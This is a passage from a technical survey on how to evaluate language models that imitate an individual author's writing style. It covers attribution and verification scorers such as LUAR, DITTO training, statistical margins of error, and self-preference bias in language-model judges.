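A low score on a new task could mean that the model failed to carry the style over, or that the scorer can't identify the author on that task. Riddell, Wang and Juola (2021), in *A Call for Clarity in Contemporary Authorship Attribution Evaluation*, show how serious the second problem can be. They trained two simple classifiers on 48 people's existing writing, using only the rates of 512 function words. When they held out one text at a time, the classifiers identified the right author for 60% of the texts. They then tested the classifiers on short neighbourhood descriptions that 21 of the same people had written on request. One classifier identified the right author for two of the 21 (9.5%) and the other for one (4.8%). Chance was 2.1%.

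This drop is striking because function words are supposed to depend little on topic. But the new texts differed in more than topic. The people wrote them for a researcher, and they may have been less formal than the training texts. Accuracy also doesn't always drop. On essays by 13 students, the same classifiers were right more often for new essays (23% to 46%) than for held-out training texts (16% to 18%).

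LUAR seems to handle a change of topic better. Gupta and Ishihara tested it on reviews by 2,144 people, none of whom had reviewed two products in the same category. Given one pair of reviews by the same person and one pair by different people, LUAR rated the first pair as more similar about 96% of the time. This is easier than picking one author out of 48, but it shows that LUAR can recognise people across product categories within one kind of writing.

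Human text from the new task can separate the two explanations for a low score. If the scorer recognises the author's real recipe emails but not the imitations, the low score is probably due to the model. A tester can use this check only on tasks for which the target author has written something.

### Changing the genre

Changing the genre makes the task harder for both the model and the scorer, and most studies avoid it. Sawant leaves it to future work. Shaikh and colleagues' CMCC data include two genres, but each student has only six texts in each, so any seven training texts must include both emails and blog posts. The model therefore never had to write in a genre it hadn't seen from the author.

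A person's emails and blog posts can differ for good reasons. An email usually has a known recipient and a practical purpose. The writer can leave out what the recipient already knows, and will be more formal with a manager than with a friend. A blog post may reach strangers, so it needs more background, and it has room for a story. Emails also typically include greetings and sign-offs. Riddell and colleagues note that many people's writing habits "vary dramatically" in short messages and informal emails, and argue that researchers should test attribution methods on a different setting or genre from the one used in training.

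Some habits may carry over from one genre to another. Ma and colleagues found that apostrophes and double quotation marks were among the ten most useful features for verification in both articles and tweets. This suggests where to look for such habits, though it doesn't prove that each journalist uses these marks the same way in both genres.

A change of genre also makes it less clear what the model should produce. Suppose the model sees someone's emails and has to write a blog post, but the person's blog is chattier than their emails. A post in the style of the emails would imitate the blog poorly, yet a scorer trained on the emails might still rate it highly. A scorer trained on the person's real blog posts would be a better test, but the emails may not contain enough information for any model to do well on it. In that case, even a model that learned everything it could from the emails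 would get a low score, so the score wouldn't show that the model had failed to learn from them.

CMCC is large enough for a small test. A tester could show the model a student's emails on five topics, ask for a blog post on the sixth, and compare the result with the student's real post and with other students' posts on the same question. Repeating this for 21 students and six topics would give 126 prompts. Ma and colleagues also mention a collection of essays, emails, text messages and memos by 112 people, which they consider too small for training modern attribution methods, but a tester could use a scorer trained on other data.

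If the tester had to score across genres, checking whether the right person was among the scorer's top eight candidates would be more informative than accuracy alone. The methods that Ma and colleagues tested seldom ranked the right journalist first across genres, but the best ones placed the right journalist in the top eight for 42% of tweets when given only the person's articles, and for 51% of articles when given only the tweets. Chance was 1.6%.

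### Whether the ranking of methods holds

Many tests are meant only to rank methods, so scores can differ between sets of prompts as long as the ranking stays the same. Sometimes the ranking changes too. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a judge to compare DITTO with few-shot prompting of GPT-4o on the same two corpora that Shaikh and colleagues used. Few-shot prompting won 76.5% of the comparisons on CCAT but only 42.5% on CMCC.

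This also differs from the original DITTO results. Shaikh and colleagues found that DITTO beat few-shot GPT-4 by much more on CCAT (average win rates of 82.5% and 53.7%) than on CMCC (71.7% and 63.9%). DITTO's later loss to few-shot prompting was on CCAT, where it had previously had its biggest lead.

Differences other than the prompts could also have affected the ranking. Cho and colleagues used a newer model for few-shot prompting and gave the judge more samples of the author's writing. They also chose the ten authors in each corpus whom the judge could identify most reliably, while Shaikh and colleagues chose authors at random.

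Larger differences seem more consistent across corpora. Few-shot prompting clearly beat zero-shot prompting on both corpora in both studies. It also had higher top-5 accuracy for every combination of model and corpus that Wang and colleagues tested both ways. The order of the models was less consistent. Gemma 3 27B had the best few-shot score of these models on news and email, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was best on Reddit and blogs. A method that leads another by a few points on one corpus may not lead on the next.

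### How many prompts are enough

Some changes in ranking are probably due to chance, because many tests use few prompts. Suppose a test has ten authors with two or three test prompts each, or about 25 prompts in total, and the imitation succeeds on 70% of them. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of independent observations. With p = 0.7 and n = 25, the margin is about 18 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 88%.

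Now suppose the tester generates 90 texts from the same 25 prompts, or three to four for each. Putting n = 90 into the formula gives a margin of about 9 points, which looks twice as precise. But the 90 results aren't independent. If a prompt happens to suit the model, most of the texts it produces will probably succeed. A better value for n is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of texts per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt. The 90 texts count as 90 independent observations if ρ is 0, but as only 25 if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 39, and the margin is about 14 points.

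The test may have fewer than 25 independent observations, because prompts for the same author aren't fully independent either. In the extreme case, it has ten, one per author, and the margin is about 28 points.

This example is simplified to assume that each text either succeeds or fails. Published win rates often average over comparisons with several opposing methods, which reduces some of the noise. For DITTO on CMCC, Shaikh and colleagues report a standard error of only 2.3 points across authors. But averaging doesn't remove the differences between people. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the author's texts, had an average win rate of 57% on the same corpus, but its rate for individual authors ranged from 18% to 86%, so a different ten students could easily have produced a different average.

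A reported margin of error also depends on which sources of variation the researchers counted. Cho and colleagues give a standard error of about 1 point for the 42.5% win rate on CMCC. Their test had three prompts for each of ten authors, and 30 simple wins and losses would give a standard error of about 9 points. Their figure therefore probably measures variation between repeated runs on the same prompts, not between different prompts. With a standard error of 9 points, 42.5% isn't clearly different from 50%, so DITTO's win over few-shot GPT-4o on CMCC could be due to chance. The 76.5% on CCAT is far enough from 50% that chance is unlikely.

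Sawant used a hierarchical bootstrap, which accounts for differences between authors. It repeatedly draws a new set of authors at random from those in the test, draws texts at random from each chosen author, and records how much the average changes. For the 22% "same author" rate, which came from 250 texts by 50 imitated bloggers, this gave a margin of 7 points. Treating the texts as independent would have given about 5.

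## Scoring with attribution and verification models

After generating the imitations, a tester has to choose a model to score them. An attribution model may assign an imitation to the target author even though a verification model rejects it, because the imitation can be closer to the target's writing than to that of anyone else on the list and still not be close.

| Scorer | What the tester has to prepare | Output |
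|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on character and word sequences | One classifier, trained on all the candidates' texts | A score for each candidate |
| Fine-tuned transformer | One neural network, trained on all the candidates' texts | A probability for each candidate |
| One language model per author | A separate model for each candidate | A perplexity for each candidate |
| LUAR | An average vector for each candidate | A similarity to each candidate |
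| Verification model | A neural network trained on pairs of texts, or a threshold | Same author or not |
| Style model | The average and spread of chosen features for each candidate | A distance from each candidate |

### Classifiers trained on the candidates

A linear classifier starts by turning each text into a long list of numbers, one for each short sequence of characters or words. Malik and Awan, for example, used sequences of two to four characters and of one or two words. A common weighting, TF-IDF, gives more importance to sequences that appear in few texts:

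x(s) = count of s in the text × (1 + log(N / n(s)))

Here N is the number of training texts, and n(s) is the number that contain the sequence s. The classifier then computes a score for each author:

score(author) = b + Σ w(s) × x(s)

Each author has their own weights w and constant b. Someone who often types "!!" will have a positive weight for that sequence, so a new text that uses it a lot will score higher for them. Malik and Awan used a support vector machine, which sets the weights to separate one author's training texts from everyone else's by the widest margin. The author with the highest score is the predicted author, and the five with the highest scores are the top five.

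A transformer, the kind of neural network that most language models use, learns its own features from the text. Wang and colleagues took two existing transformers, Longformer and ModernBERT, and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a new task. Each network reads up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number z for each author. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

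P(author a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

The sum runs over all candidates b. If the numbers for three authors are 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training raises the probability of the true author. The probabilities always add to 100%, so the network can give one candidate 99% even when the text resembles none of them.

### One language model per author

Like Stropkay and colleagues, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024), in *ALMs*, used a separate model for each author, but they fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an existing small language model, instead of training from scratch. They scored each copy's predictions of the unknown text with perplexity:

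perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

Here t is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. The predicted author is the one whose model has the lowest perplexity.

This method can use evidence from rare words, which most counting methods have to ignore. Huang and colleagues argue that the word "baseball" reveals little about who wrote a text about baseball, but that a baseball metaphor in a text about something else would be very surprising from most authors and less so from one who often uses such metaphors. The first claim holds only if no candidate writes about baseball more than the others. If one of them is a sports journalist, that person's model will predict a baseball story better, whatever its style. Huang and colleagues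 acknowledge that topic may have helped their scores.

### LUAR and nearest-profile attribution

The scorers described so far must be trained on each candidate's writing. LUAR is trained on other people's writing and can then compare authors it has never seen. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues trained it on Reddit comments by a million users (*Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, 2021). The network combines short excerpts from up to 16 comments by one person into a single vector of 512 numbers.

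Each training step uses 256 collections of comments, two from each of 128 people. For collection i and the other collection j by the same person, training tries to increase:

log [exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_k / τ)]

Here z is a vector scaled to length 1, k runs over the other 255 collections, and τ is 0.01. The formula rewards the network when the two collections by one person are more similar to each other than to the other 254. Because τ is so small, a 0.01 difference in similarity changes a term in the formula by a factor of about 2.7.

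To attribute a text, Malik and Awan averaged the vectors of each candidate's known texts into a profile. They then chose the profile with the highest cosine similarity to the new text:

cosine similarity = (x · p) / (|x| × |p|)

Here x is the vector of the new text, p is the profile, and |x| and |p| are their lengths. Suppose there are two candidates, Ana and Ben, and each vector has three numbers instead of 512. Ana's known texts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), so her profile is (0.9, 0.3, 0). Ben's are (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), so his profile is (0.3, 0.9, 0). The third number stands for habits of language models, which neither person has.

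| New text | Vector | Similarity to Ana | Similarity to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text by Ana | (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Imitation of Ana | (0.4, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The imitation's similarity to Ana's profile is (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (1.005 × 0.949), or 0.44. Ana's profile is the nearest, so the imitation counts as a success under nearest-profile attribution. But the similarity between Ana's and Ben's profiles is 0.60, so by this measure Ben's writing is more like Ana's than the imitation is. The ranking doesn't show this because it depends only on which candidate is nearest.

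### Verification models and thresholds

Verification requires a yes-or-no answer, which commonly comes from either a trained classifier or a threshold on a similarity score. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on pairs of texts, 40% of them by the same author, to output 1 for the same author and 0 for different authors. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes a fine-tuned version of LUAR that counts any similarity above 0.5 as the same author. The imitation of Ana, with a similarity of 0.44, would fail at that threshold.

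A threshold only makes sense for the scorer and the kind of text it came from, so a tester can't reuse one from another study without checking it on human text. Gupta and Ishihara looked for the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) that best separated pairs of Amazon reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. For LUAR, same-author pairs averaged 0.197 and different-author pairs 0.371, and the best threshold was 0.265. For five other embedding models, the best threshold ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. Even a repackaged version of the same LUAR model had a threshold of 0.396 and was less accurate.

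A yes or no also hides how strong the evidence is. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, converted scores into log-likelihood ratios, which forensic scientists use to report evidence:

LLR = log [P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors)]

If a score is ten times as common among same-author pairs as among different-author pairs, the ratio is 10 and its base-10 logarithm is 1. A negative logarithm favours different authors, and one near zero is weak evidence either way.

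Verification models can also do attribution by comparing a text with each candidate, but this may be less accurate than using a model trained for attribution. In *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*, Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022) compared two versions of BERT, an older transformer, on five attribution datasets. The version trained for attribution averaged 76.8% accuracy, and the one trained for verification averaged 59.9%. On one dataset, training the verifier on hard-to-distinguish pairs of texts by different authors raised its accuracy from 67.2% to 72.4%.

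### Distance from a style model

A style model uses features that researchers chose in advance. Wang and colleagues took theirs from LIWC, which counts words in linguistic and psychological categories, and WritePrints, a set of vocabulary and syntax measures. They computed the Mahalanobis distance between a text and an author's usual values:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x contains the text's feature values, μ contains the author's averages, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the text's value and the author's average. If an author's sentences average 15 words with a standard deviation of 3, a text averaging 21 has a D of 2. With several features, Σ also keeps related habits, such as long sentences and frequent commas, from counting twice.

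A researcher can look up which features made a text distant, but Σ is hard to estimate from little text. LIWC alone has about 100 features, while Wang and colleagues had an average of only 26 training emails per Enron employee. That is too few to measure how so many features vary together, so a tester would have to use fewer features or simplify Σ.

### The study by Wang and colleagues

The September 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, outlined in the first section, used four corpora whose test halves contain 40,059 texts by 400 authors. Six language models each wrote a few-shot imitation of every text, and four of them also wrote a zero-shot version. The models always chose the most likely next token, which makes the results easier to reproduce.

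The table gives top-5 accuracy for the four models that the researchers tested both zero-shot and few-shot. Each cell lists the zero-shot figure first.

| Writer | News (CCAT50) | Email (Enron) | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real authors | 94.9% | 79.8% | 89.7% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% → 86.6% | 28.6% → 59.7% | 18.8% → 27.1% | 17.2% → 39.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.8% → 87.4% | 27.6% → 56.5% | 19.0% → 26.3% | 16.1% → 38.5% |
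| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.7% → 92.2% | 28.9% → 59.6% | 19.1% → 35.6% | 19.6% → 44.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.3% → 93.3% | 27.1% → 62.4% | 19.2% → 30.5% | 18.9% → 39.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 3.3% | 5% | 5% |

The few-shot imitations came within 2 to 8 points of the real authors on news, but fell more than 50 points short on Reddit and blogs. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can partly imitate people in structured genres such as news and email, but struggle with informal writing.

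The zero-shot scores make the conclusion about news doubtful. The samples added only 2 to 7 points on news, where the final score was high, compared with 20 to 25 on blogs, where it was low. They added 29 to 35 points on email, though some of that gain may come from copied names and sign-offs, as the section on corpora explained. A later section covers ways to correct for the zero-shot score.

The verification models compared each imitation with the real text that its summary came from. The table shows how often they judged that the same author wrote both, and the range across language models.

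| | News | Email | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot imitations accepted | 93–94% | 85–86% | 49–57% | 8–10% |
| Few-shot imitations accepted | 95–97% | 96–97% | 50–66% | 17–21% |
| Verifier's accuracy on human pairs | 89.2% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 91.4% |

Wang and colleagues also ran the texts through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It classified at least 99% of the real texts as human. The highest share of imitations it classified as human was 54%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on email. No model got above 19% on blogs, and without samples, no model exceeded 5% on any corpus. The researchers warn that GPTZero may be better at detecting OpenAI's models than others, so these figures don't rank the models reliably. But they show that most of the imitations still had features that distinguished them from human writing.

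### Comparing acceptance with accuracy

On news, the verifier accepted 95% to 97% of few-shot imitations, although its accuracy on human pairs was only 89%. This doesn't mean that the imitations were more convincing than the journalists' own articles. Accuracy on human pairs combines two kinds of correct answer:

accuracy = 0.4 × (same-author pairs accepted) + 0.6 × (different-author pairs rejected)

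The figure for imitations is an acceptance rate, so a fair comparison would need the verifier's acceptance rate on real same-author pairs. Its accuracy of 89.2% also counts correct rejections of different-author pairs. The verifier could have reached that accuracy by accepting 73% of same-author pairs and rejecting every different-author pair, or by accepting every same-author pair and rejecting 82% of the others. It could therefore have accepted the imitations either more often or less often than real same-author pairs.

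By the same calculation, the verifier's 91.4% accuracy on blogs means it must have accepted at least 78% of real same-author pairs. It accepted only 17% to 21% of the imitations, so they fell well short of the real bloggers on this test.

The pairs also differ in content. Two real articles by one journalist usually report different events, while an imitation and its original report the same event because the prompt summarised the original. A verifier that uses content will match the imitation pair more easily. This probably explains much of the news result, since the verifier accepted 93% to 94% of imitations even when the language model had seen none of the journalist's work.

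The verifier rejected most blog imitations, even though they also share their content with the originals. Its training may explain the difference. Journalists stick to their beats, so shared subject matter is a good sign that two news articles have the same author. Bloggers write about many things, so a verifier trained on blogs has to rely more on other cues. A tester could check this explanation by pairing each article with another journalist's report of the same event. If the verifier accepted those pairs too, it would be matching articles by their story.

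### When the scorers disagree

In their follow-up on the choice of samples, Wang and colleagues applied three of the scorers to the same few-shot imitations. The figures are averages for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Measure | News | Email | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target author in the attribution model's top five | 90% | 69% | 35% | 44% |
| Accepted by the verification model | 96% | 95% | 68% | 19% |
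| Closer to the target's style model than to any other | 60% | 72% | 72% | 83% |

The verification model gave blogs the lowest score and news the highest, and the style model did the opposite. On blogs, the style model matched the imitations to the right person about as often as it matched real posts (82% in the main study). So the finding that language models struggle with informal writing depends partly on which model does the scoring.

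The 83% only shows which style model was nearest, as in the example of Ana and Ben, so it doesn't establish that the imitation succeeded. The imitations were still further from their targets than real texts were. LIWC also includes subject categories, such as work and family, so part of the match may have come from the content summary. Wang and colleagues didn't report this measure for zero-shot text, so it isn't clear how much the samples contributed.

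Changing the samples could also affect one measure more than another. When the researchers chose samples about as long as the test text, attribution accuracy on Reddit hardly changed, while style-model accuracy fell from 72% to 57%.

### Newer models and other verifiers

The language models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Gupta and Ishihara tested later models in December 2025 and January 2026. They gave each model three reviews by an Amazon customer and had it write a new one about a different type of product. An imitation succeeded if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.265.

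| Model | Average distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.435 to 0.484 | 0% |

For comparison, reviews by two different people were 0.371 apart on average. The copying mentioned in the previous section explains much of Gemini's lead. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, while two sets of real reviews by the same people shared only 58. A prompt that forbade copying reduced the number to 690. A tester who uses LUAR should therefore also check for overlap with the samples.

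These success rates are low even though the test was lenient in one respect. An imitation could pass while being twice as far from a customer's samples as that customer's own reviews were from each other. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 customers with the most consistent reviews, and each customer's reviews were only 0.131 apart on average.

The two studies are not evidence that newer models are worse at imitation, because they used different texts and scorers. Wang and colleagues' verifier compared texts with the same content, while Gupta and Ishihara deliberately changed the product category. Models have also improved since January 2026. Desai and colleagues' Reddit imitations came from the more recent Claude Opus 5.5, but that model also did the scoring, so their results aren't comparable either.

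The result of a verification test depends heavily on its design. Zeng and Nini asked GPT-4o to imitate Enron employees, people sending text messages and Twitter users, then applied six verification methods, including LUAR. Most of the log-likelihood ratios were negative on all three corpora, so the methods generally rejected the imitations. More elaborate prompts, including one that had the model draft several plans and vote on them, made little difference. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' verifier had accepted about 96% of GPT-4o's Enron imitations.

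Zeng and Nini point out that they used established methods, while Wang and colleagues used a custom neural network. That may partly explain the different results, but the tests also differed in other ways. Zeng and Nini's emails had no signatures or routine greetings and closings for GPT-4o to copy. GPT-4o also had to rewrite someone else's text, and the result was compared with the target's known writing, not with an original on the same subject. These differences removed clues that could have helped an imitation pass in the earlier study. Rewriting may also be harder than writing from a summary, because traces of the original writer's wording can remain. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither gives a general rate at which imitations pass verification.

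### How much data each scorer needs

Scorers that learn about each candidate from scratch need the most text. Huang and colleagues compared their method with earlier results on two corpora.

| Method | Blogs (about 1,300 texts per author) | News (100 texts per author) |
|---|---|---|
| One language model per author | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 75.0% | 65.7% |
| Classifier on short sequences | 72.3% | 76.7% |

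The classifier did best on news, where there was less text per author, and worst on blogs, where there was more. Tyo and colleagues found a similar pattern across seven attribution datasets. Classifiers on short sequences were more accurate than BERT on five of them, with an average accuracy of 76.5% against 66.7%. BERT was more accurate on the two with the most words per author. The simple classifier is therefore a sensible first choice for a corpus of ordinary size.

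Training one language model per author takes more computing, since a test with 150 candidates needs 150 models. Huang and colleagues' method needed only 40 tokens of the text being scored to reach 70% accuracy on blogs, but 400 on news. So blog imitations of a few sentences may be long enough to score this way, while news imitations should be closer to full articles.

LUAR needs no training on the candidates, so it suits tests with only a few texts per person. But its scores for single texts are unreliable. Sawant found that LUAR gave a same-author pair of blog posts a higher similarity than a different-author pair 76% of the time. Pooling five posts on each side raised this to 96%. Pooling several imitations of the same author should also help, although the result then describes the set rather than any one text.

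### How much topic affects each scorer

Topic can affect every scorer in the table. Even short character sequences contain parts of topical words. However, Tyo and colleagues report that earlier researchers found classifiers based on short sequences the most robust when authors swapped topics between training and testing.

LUAR was trained on a large and varied group of authors, which was meant to make it favour style because style is more stable than topic. But *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), a study of this type of model, notes that fully separating the two "may be beyond reach". *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 ways of representing text on 96 datasets. One version of LUAR was best at finding other texts by the same author, scoring 78 out of 100, while StyleDistance, an embedding designed to isolate style from topic,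 scored 50. On tasks that required matching texts by style, some with a distractor on the same topic, StyleDistance scored 44 and LUAR about 20. The best scorer for identifying authors may therefore not be the best for measuring style alone.

### Scoring text unlike the training data

LUAR, like the scorers in the previous two sections, can lose accuracy when the kind of text changes. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues measured how often a model ranked the right author among the eight nearest matches. Their Reddit-trained model did so for 69% of Amazon reviewers but only 42% of fan-fiction writers. Models trained on Amazon reviews and fan fiction did so for only 24% and 12% of Reddit users. The researchers attribute the Reddit-trained model's better transfer to Reddit's size and variety of topics, and conclude that neural authorship models are not universal.

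Imitations are harder to score because most scorers were trained only on human writing. Malik and Awan found that two scorers can respond very differently to AI rewriting. The researchers had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite people's texts to be clearer and more professional, then tried to identify who wrote the originals.

| Corpus | Stylometric classifier, before → after | LUAR, before → after |
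|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 81% → 43% | 82% → 15% |
| Email | 94% → 65% | 71% → 19% |
| News | 91% → 81% | 71% → 70% |

The two scorers were about equally accurate on the original blogs, but LUAR's accuracy fell much further after rewriting. The larger drop may be the better result, since the rewriting kept the content and removed much of the style. The stylometric classifier could still use names and topical words that survived. On news, LUAR's accuracy barely changed, probably because the journalists' beats were still recognisable. Testing the scorers only on human-written blogs would not have revealed the difference between them.

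Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may also be partly detecting signs of machine writing that have nothing to do with the target author. In their study, it rejected imitations more reliably than real texts by the wrong person. On Enron, its rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations, so it rejected at most 59% of the real different-author pairs. GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the target authors' writing, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

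Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on LUAR vectors to identify a review's source, either a person or one of six language models, and it was right 87% of the time. In Sawant's test, imitations of different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.86 to each other but 0.52 to real posts. A verification threshold set on human text would probably reject nearly all such imitations, including any that had captured some of the blogger's habits.

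A ranking is less affected, because signs of machine writing should lower the similarity to every candidate by roughly the same amount. Sawant's imitations averaged 0.497 similarity to their targets and 0.459 to other bloggers, a small difference that can still show up in a ranking.

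## Scoring with a language model as judge

A tester can show a general-purpose language model some of the author's writing and ask it to score the imitations, instead of training a classifier. This needs very little text by the author, but what the score means depends on the question and on what else the tester gives the model.

In the best-known benchmark built on attribution data, Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4 compare outputs from two methods with one text by the author. They reported each method's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, instead of attribution accuracy.

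### How DITTO trains a model

DITTO, the training method the benchmark was meant to test, builds its own comparison pairs on the assumption that the author's text is always better than the model's, so nobody has to compare texts.

1. Fine-tune a language model briefly on the author's seven training texts. The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open model.
2. Have the model write ten texts of its own for each of the seven prompts.
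3. Pair these with the author's texts, always marking the author's text as the better one, and train the model on the pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated model.

Later rounds also reuse old samples. About 70% of the pairs compare the author's text with the current model's, and 20% compare it with an earlier version's. The other 10% compare a newer version's text with an older one's, assuming that the model improves as it trains.

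The training in step 3 uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here w is the better text and l is the worse one. π is the probability the model now gives a text, π₀ is the probability it gave after step 1, β is a constant (0.05 in these tests), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the author's text becomes more likely relative to the model's own. The whole process took about 15 minutes per author, compared with two minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

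These pairs contrast the author with the model but not with other people, so DITTO could learn both how this author writes and how people in general write differently from a language model. A scorer that can't distinguish the two will give credit for sounding human as well as for sounding like the author.

### The comparisons and their results

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate DITTO model for each of 20 authors, ten students from CMCC and ten journalists from CCAT. They compared DITTO with six other methods, including SPIN, an earlier method that also trains a model against its own samples. As a reference, GPT-4 received a text by the author that the methods hadn't trained on. Judges can favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

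| Method | Win rate on CMCC | Win rate on CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 27.33% | 18.06% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 31.89% | 19.35% |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 46.89% | 40.37% |
| SPIN | 51.56% | 62.13% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.78% | 73.89% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 63.89% | 53.70% |
| DITTO | 71.67% | 82.50% |

Across authors, DITTO's win rate ranged from 58% to 82% on CMCC and from 72% to 93% on CCAT. It came first or joint first for nine of the ten journalists but only five of the ten students. Its lead over few-shot GPT-4 on CMCC wasn't statistically significant.

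Each column averages 50%, because every win for one method is a loss for another. A method's win rate therefore depends on which other methods it is compared with. DITTO's would probably fall if the researchers dropped the two zero-shot methods, even though its texts would be the same. The table also can't show whether any of the methods imitates well, because the win rates might not change even if all seven improved greatly and equally.

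The researchers also used GPT-4's judgements to tune the methods' settings on one author from each corpus. This is a sensible way to save money, but if the judge has a quirk, tuning can select settings that score well because of it.

### How the researchers checked the judge

Shaikh and colleagues first tested whether GPT-4 could tell people's writing apart. They gave it a text by one CMCC student and asked it to choose between another text by that student and a text by someone else on the same topic. It was right in 81.79% of 950 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can recognise a person's writing from one sample.

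It also means that the judge was wrong almost one time in five. If its errors are random, they pull win rates towards 50%:

observed win rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

Here a is the judge's accuracy and p is the share of comparisons in which the method really is closer. With a = 0.82, a method that is closer 90% of the time would win only about 76% of comparisons. Random errors therefore make good methods look less good without changing which one is ahead, though systematic errors can change the order.

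The check also covered only human writing from CMCC, and two imitations of one student may be harder to tell apart than texts by two students. The judge's accuracy was not measured on CCAT, where DITTO had its biggest lead.

In another check, GPT-4 chose between the author's text and its own zero-shot output. It picked the author's text 98.8% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the judge isn't overly biased towards its own writing. The result rules out a very strong bias, but a judge could pass this check without recognising the author, by picking the text that sounds more human.

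That matters because the prompt asked which option "was written by the human author", although in the main test a language model had written both. A judge that looked for signs of human writing would often favour DITTO, since training on human text moves a model away from its default style. Shaikh and colleagues observed that few-shot outputs still sounded like GPT compared with DITTO's. The win rates may therefore reflect how human the text sounds as well as how closely it resembles the author's writing.

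Comparing the author's model with a model fitted to somebody else can separate sounding like the author from sounding human. Both models have learned from human writing, so sounding human shouldn't decide the result. In *SeenRef*, Jung and An (2026) made this comparison with adapters, small sets of extra weights, each trained on up to eight comments by one person. Language-model judges preferred the right person's adapter in 63.4% of judgements when they saw comments that weren't in its training data. The judges therefore detected something specific to the person, but the margin was not large. Jung and An used ordinary fine-tuning rather than DITTO, so the figure doesn't show how much of DITTO's lead is specific to each author.

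### Whether a judge favours its own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's text too highly. The 98.8% result is consistent with a moderate self-preference. Suppose the judge picks the human text over its own model's text with probability σ(s − b), where s is how much closer the human text is to the author's sample and b is the self-preference. With s = 5 and no self-preference, the judge would be right 99.3% of the time. With b = 0.6, it would still be right 98.8% of the time. But if the judge compared its own model's text with another model's, and both were equally close to the author's sample, the same bias would make it pick its own model's text 65% of the time.

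In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave GPT-4o a harder choice. The model received a 500-word passage and two continuations, one by the original author and one by a language model told to match the passage's style, and had to pick the original author's. For comparison, Abbas also used the style embedding of Wegmann and colleagues to pick the continuation more similar to the passage.

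| Scorer | Accuracy when GPT-4o wrote the other text | Accuracy when Llama 70B wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.7% | 84.7% |
| Style embedding | 81.5% | 80.5% |

GPT-4o, the judge, was much less accurate when the competing text was its own than when it was Llama's, while the embedding was about equally accurate on both. Self-preference would explain this, but so would GPT-4o imitating better than Llama in ways that the embedding doesn't measure.

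Accuracy also varied widely by genre. When GPT-4o had to choose between a human continuation and its own, it picked the human one for 96% of fiction passages but only 33% of podcast transcripts, which is worse than guessing. Real speech is untidy, and the judge may have mistaken the tidier text for the human one. A tester should therefore check a judge on the genre being tested, and against imitations written with samples of the author's work. The outputs in the DITTO check were written without such samples, which may be why that check was so easy.

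GPT-4 was the judge in the DITTO results, so self-preference would have helped GPT-4's own outputs and can't explain why DITTO beat them. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that the Turbo versions of GPT-4 favoured their own outputs more, and chose an older version as the judge. They still warn that the bias probably inflates scores for text that reads like a language model's. Using a judge from another developer reduces the problem, but a judge can be biased towards a method even if it wrote none of that method's text.

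### Giving the judge the writer's instructions

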